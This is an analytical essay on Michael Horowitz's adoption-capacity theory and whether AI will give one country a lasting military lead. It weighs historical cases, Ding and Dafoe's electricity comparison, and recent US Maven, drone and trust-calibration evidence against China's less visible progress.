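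Second place also looks more valuable to a state with nuclear weapons. Horowitz helped edit a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off any network. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade such a power. If Fearon is right, no lead in AI would bring the "complete world domination" in Bostrom's definition while such rivals exist. Countries without nuclear weapons have no such protection, and deterrence would not stop the leader from dominating the world economy.

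### The 2025 Foreign Affairs article

In September 2025 Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn published *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that the United States should treat its AI competition with China as a marathon. Researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the finish line would be, and sprinting towards it could hinder the use of existing AI.

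Horowitz and Kahn based part of their case on the weaknesses of the models of the day, and some of this has dated quickly. They wrote that the most advanced language models still had many of their 2022 problems, including shallow reasoning, brittle generalisation (failing when a task differs from the training examples), poor long-term memory, an inability to keep learning, and making things up. The leading models now solve open research problems in mathematics, so their reasoning is no longer shallow. Brittleness is easier to find in the followers' models, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker results on private tests suggest. Models do still make things up. The forecast that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent was reasonable in 2025, but it is less secure now that some of the weaknesses it relied on have faded.

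The historical part of the article is more convincing. Nikola Tesla developed alternating current more than a century after Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning, and most homes did not have power outlets until many years later. No single inventor or company captured the world market. The German engineer Nicholas Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company that succeeded through better production. In an essay summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly conclude that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion and that AGI is not a clear threshold.

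These precedents have a serious gap, because the lock-in argument depends on AI designing its own successors, which engines and power stations did not do. The history of electricity is a good guide to how long factories and ministries take to reorganise around a new technology, but we can learn little from it about how fast a technology can improve once it does part of the research.

### An argument about narrow AI in an age of general models

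Horowitz considered only narrow AI in 2018, so he could sort military uses by whether they had a civilian counterpart. General models make that distinction harder to draw, because a company that sells a model able to plan, write software and digest many documents is also selling much of what a military headquarters needs.

Joshi told ChinaTalk, as an example, that American commands helping Ukraine have worked on systems that combine Russian phone records, satellite images, radar and radio signals into one picture, so that commanders can act faster than the enemy. Civilians also combine many kinds of information, but the phone records, the links to weapons and the protection against jamming are not for sale. Horowitz's second scenario is still plausible for the complete military system, but less so for the model at its centre.

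Horowitz's basic question, how quickly others can get a new capability, applies as well to general models as it did to narrow ones. Adoption-capacity theory fits general models less well, because he built it on innovations that a rival could study and decide whether to adopt. It doesn't account for a technology that changes substantially every few months and helps to produce its next version. The theory can still help predict which armed forces will use AI well, but it can't rule out a runaway lead in the technology.

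### Pressure to race at either speed

Horowitz expects the major powers to face a *security dilemma* whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Governments will hurry to keep up if AI spreads quickly, but they will also hurry if it spreads slowly, because they fear a rival will gain an advantage they can't quickly copy.

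Secrecy makes both situations worse. A rival's progress in AI is hard to observe, so Horowitz expects governments to assume the worst. In his 2025 argument against a surprise attack, he draws a more comforting conclusion from the same fact, since a state that can't see its rival's progress doesn't know when to strike. Poor visibility probably makes a sudden attack less attractive and an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

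Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about which danger is greater. Sarah Kreps thinks the main risk is a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say a treaty would be difficult because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets to check compliance. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware.

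No such arrangement exists, and existing measurements cover only part of the field. CAISI can score a Chinese model that anyone may download, but not one that the Chinese military does not release.

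## The case that organisation decides who gains

A state that obtains a new military technology still has to learn how to fight with it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz expects this step to matter a great deal whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. He writes that even if the United States, China and Russia ended up with similar levels of AI, how they used it would matter most.

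According to adoption-capacity theory, strong militaries should have the most trouble with innovations that disrupt how they work. Horowitz thinks the leading power, which in 2018 was the United States, runs the greatest risk. Reformers find it hard to argue for upheaval in an organisation whose leaders believe it is winning, and those leaders may keep believing this until it loses.

### The Royal Navy and the aircraft carrier

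Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, and at first they saw the carrier as a support ship whose aircraft would spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that the aircraft could attack the enemy themselves, making the carrier a mobile airfield and the main striking force of a fleet. Admirals who had spent their careers on battleships found this idea hard to accept.

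A navy that accepts the aircraft carrier also has to launch and land aircraft on a moving ship and coordinate them with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. China's navy had been working on this for two decades by 2018 and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only starting to become competent.

Horowitz's account simplifies the history. He told Lindsay in *Are We Ready?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from late 2025, that the British still viewed carriers as spotters in the Second World War. Yet in November 1940 aircraft from a British carrier put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. By then Britain's bigger problem was its naval aircraft. The Royal Air Force had controlled naval aviation for most of the period between the wars, and the navy entered the war with too few planes, many of them outdated. That was also an organisational failure,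 but it came from dividing responsibility between two services rather than from admirals' loyalty to the battleship. The United States also built far more carriers during the war than Britain could afford, so organisation explains only part of the change in naval power.

The same navy had made its own fleet obsolete in 1906 by launching *Dreadnought*, so leading powers don't always resist change. Adoption-capacity theory can explain both decisions. *Dreadnought* was expensive but left battleship officers in charge, whereas the carrier threatened their position.

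### Prussia in 1870 and Germany in 1940

Prussia was the first to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph, though it had invented none of them. Its army used them to move and direct large forces quickly, and it beat France in the war of 1870–71. The French infantry had the better rifle, but French mobilisation was slow and confused. Equipment still mattered, since Prussia had better artillery. Other armies then reorganised along similar lines, which shows that good organisation can also spread and that a lead based on it may not last.

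In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Horowitz attributes Germany's large advantage to blitzkrieg, its way of combining them, and presents the campaign as the most extreme example of what could be at stake with AI. The historian Ernest May, whose book on the campaign Horowitz cites, puts more weight on surprise. The main German attack came through the Ardennes, where the French high command did not expect it. A gamble that succeeded once is weaker evidence that organisation decides who gains than Prussia's years of preparation are.

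In all three cases, too, the evidence that one side was better organised is that it won. Horowitz admits a version of this problem when he warns that cultural explanations can become circular, since it is hard to tell whether a military can adopt something until it has tried. He does suggest signs to look for in advance. Militaries that are younger, spend heavily on research and define their main task broadly should find it easier to change. These signs are mixed for the American military, which spends heavily on research but is not young.

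### Project Maven and the X-47B

Horowitz applied the argument to two American programmes. One was Project Maven, a drone-video programme that began in 2017. He called it a *sustaining* technology, a term from business research for one that improves what an organisation already does. He expected it to meet little resistance because nobody's status in the armed forces depended on watching hours of video.

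The X-47B was an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. A stealthy, armed successor might have taken over missions from naval aviators. The Navy instead put its money into the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker that refuels crewed aircraft such as the F-35. Horowitz blamed bureaucratic resistance for the failure to fund the X-47B. He wrote that the choice might come to look like "the canary in the coal mine" if the American military fell behind because it had failed to adopt AI and robotics.

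The parallel with the 1918 carrier is close, since the new machine was again used to support the old one. But the Navy also had a practical reason: it was using fighters to refuel other fighters and wanted to free them from that job. An observer in 2018 could not tell whether the decision was a sensible first step or a failure of imagination, and Horowitz worded his warning conditionally.

### How slow adoption can cancel a head start

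Some simple arithmetic shows when organisation matters most. The example is an illustration with invented numbers, and it is not Horowitz's:

*Leader's head start = follower's delay in obtaining the technology + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time*

Suppose the follower obtains the technology 8 months after the leader and needs 36 months to put it into service, while the leader needs 60. The leader's head start is 8 + 36 − 60 = −16 months, so the follower fields the capability 16 months before the country that invented it. If the technology is so hard to copy that the follower obtains it 180 months after the leader, the same adoption times leave the leader 156 months ahead.

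The follower's faster adoption saves it 24 months in both cases, which is decisive if the technology arrives within a year but almost irrelevant if it takes fifteen years. Horowitz's claim about organisation is therefore much stronger for AI that spreads quickly. If AI spreads slowly, organisation can still determine the ranking among the few powers able to develop it, but it can't do much for anyone else.

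The arithmetic treats adoption as a one-time event. AI models change every few months, so a model that takes a force 60 months to field will be long out of date unless the force has also learned to replace models along the way.

### Ding and Dafoe on electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, object that theories of military innovation are based on fairly narrow technologies, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe works at the AI company DeepMind. They point out that scholars applied these theories to AI while comparing AI to electricity, so the two studied electricity itself.

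They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many modest uses rather than one decisive weapon. It also makes the whole economy more productive, including the factories that supply the military. Both effects take decades, because other equipment, skills and organisations have to change too. The armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology gain most.

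The history of electricity fits the first part well. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical systems for aiming naval guns, not the death rays that writers predicted in the 1890s. The U.S. Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. Civilian industry also competed for skilled people. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the U.S. Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

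Ding and Dafoe test the claim about industry by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military was keen on electricity. It funded research, trained scientists and in 1904 became the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it did not match Britain's 1910 electricity output per person until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could listen to Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

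Russia might simply have been poor or badly run, so Ding and Dafoe check its record with submarines, a narrow technology from the same period. Russia did much better with them. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912. Its *Bars*-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic, while British submarines there sank 15. The comparison is clever, but the evidence is thin because it covers two countries and the number of ships sunk depends on how many boats each side had in the area and what shipping passed them.

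Ding and Dafoe present their findings as a challenge to Horowitz, whom they quote as expecting commercially driven AI to narrow gaps between militaries, though they acknowledge in a note that he also listed reasons why it might not. Both sides agree that buying a technology is not the same as adopting it, but they disagree about what usually hinders adoption. Horowitz mainly blames careers and habits inside the armed forces, which put the leading power at risk, while Ding and Dafoe put more weight on the supply of engineers and infrastructure outside them, which favours a leading power with a strong AI industry. The U.S. Navy's trouble with radio fits Horowitz's explanation better than theirs.

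A strong industry also helps only if it will work with the military. Google, Horowitz's example of such a partnership, decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested.

Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz more sharply on timing. They think that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Horowitz looked only two decades ahead in his 2018 analysis.

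Ding extended the argument to whole economies in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, which takes a large pool of ordinary engineers, than by dominating a new industry. Japan, one of his cases, led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which made more use of computers. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the American rate of computer use was nearly double Japan's in 2000–05. But Japan's property and stock markets collapsed around 1990, and the long slump that followed could explain both its slow growth and its slower spending on computers.

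### Maven's growth and American adoption

Maven has largely developed as Horowitz expected, although it started slowly. In October 2022, plans to divide the project among permanent owners had stalled (Demarest 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In May 2024, the software company Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 the system had more than 100,000 users (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*) that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

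*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes an official's estimate that the American military could process under 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, Maven could process targets almost fifteen times faster than the military struck them, so the limit is now aircraft, munitions and human approval. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, argues that the faster strikes brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. That would make Maven a very successful technology but not a military innovation by Horowitz's definition.

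Office use has grown even faster. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI-first" force, and the number of staff using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June, according to Fortune (2026). That is still less than half of the workforce, and the quality of the work is unclear. The Pentagon spent relatively little on the frontier companies. In mid-2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each, according to the newsletter Pantheon Insights. Even at their maximum value, these contracts total less than 0.1% of the 2026 defence budget of roughly $1 trillion, although Maven and drones are funded separately.

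In August 2025, *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) criticised the Pentagon for moving its central AI office, which Radha Plumb had once led, into the research department. Plumb and Horowitz argued that adoption would decide whether the American or the Chinese military won the AI race, and that the move would slow adoption. The number of users has since soared, so the warning was wrong on that measure. It may still prove right about harder changes, such as who gets promoted and which aircraft the services buy.

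### Uncrewed aircraft and the habits of pilots

Drones have met much more of the resistance that Horowitz described. Steckler served in a squadron that paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, a scheme the Army ran from 2014 to 2025. The Army treated the drone as an extra sensor for helicopter pilots. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches handled easily, and some units left theirs at home when they deployed. Reporting success helped careers more than reporting problems did, and the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing its end.

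The Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme, which Horowitz helped to launch, would deliver thousands of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025, but it delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. Horowitz told Lindsay that he had wanted ten times the funding. Two officials told Steckler that money was only part of the problem. The programme had to work through the services' existing contracts, and committees of officers chose the drones.

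A faster American success came from copying Iran, which made the world's leading military the fast follower in this case. A small company reverse-engineered the LUCAS attack drone from Iran's Shahed, and the drone went from contract to combat in less than a year.

Larger uncrewed combat aircraft are now arriving too. The American company Anduril had begun producing Fury, a jet-powered drone, in Ohio by April 2026, according to *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), a *New York Times* article. The Air Force calls such drones *collaborative combat aircraft* and plans to fly several of them alongside each crewed fighter. Horowitz suspects this may be a transitional stage, with humans moving further back as autonomy improves. For now the pilot stays at the centre, which makes the drones easier for an air force run by pilots to accept. This arrangement repeats the choice the Army made with the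 Apache and the Shadow, though with a far more capable drone.

In late 2025 Horowitz gave the Pentagon a grade of "C+ to B-" for adopting new technology.

### Trusting a machine the right amount

Faster adoption isn't always better. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes three stages in how people come to trust a technology. Early on, they expect too much of it and show *automation bias*, accepting a machine's judgement where their own would be better. A *trust gap* follows accidents and disappointments, and in this stage the technology is better than its users believe. With experience, they reach *calibration*, when their expectations match what the technology can do.

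Horowitz gives military examples of trusting a technology too much and too little. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and they shot some down. In the American Civil War, Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked, which probably hurt their army on the battlefield. Horowitz calls the model notional and notes that some technologies do not go through the early hype.

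Under this model, adoption time should run until a force's people know when to overrule the AI, even if the software is on every desk before then. Counting users doesn't measure this. Training and testing both help, but in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent. Steckler reports that a warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off installing an AI update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Without good tests, nobody can tell whether he trusted the update too little or was right to wait.

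Horowitz also makes a stronger version of his claim about organisation, writing that leadership in technology is "less than half the battle" in the relationship between technology and military power. He cites research on military innovation to support this, but nobody has measured how much technology and organisation each contribute.

### What is known about China's armed forces

Far less is known about adoption in China. Plumb and Horowitz wrote that it was accelerating but gave no figures, and there is no public count of users to compare with Maven's. China displayed an uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, which shows that it can build one but not whether its squadrons can use it. Steckler cites reports that Chinese soldiers are training for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. China also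 has a large industrial advantage in small drones, holding more than 80 percent of the world's commercial market.

Horowitz's theory does not clearly favour China. As the challenger, China has less invested in old ways of fighting. But Horowitz cites research showing that militaries often copy the visible structure of stronger ones even when it doesn't suit them, and China has been building carriers and crewed fighters. In his 2026 article, he adds that autocratic governments distrust their soldiers and so have more reason to hand decisions to machines. That could speed up adoption and make automation bias more dangerous.

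Governments have had little success agreeing on how to use military AI. In February 2026 a summit in Spain produced a non-binding statement on responsible use. Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 countries endorsed it, compared with about 60 at each of the two earlier summits. The United States and China did not endorse the statement.
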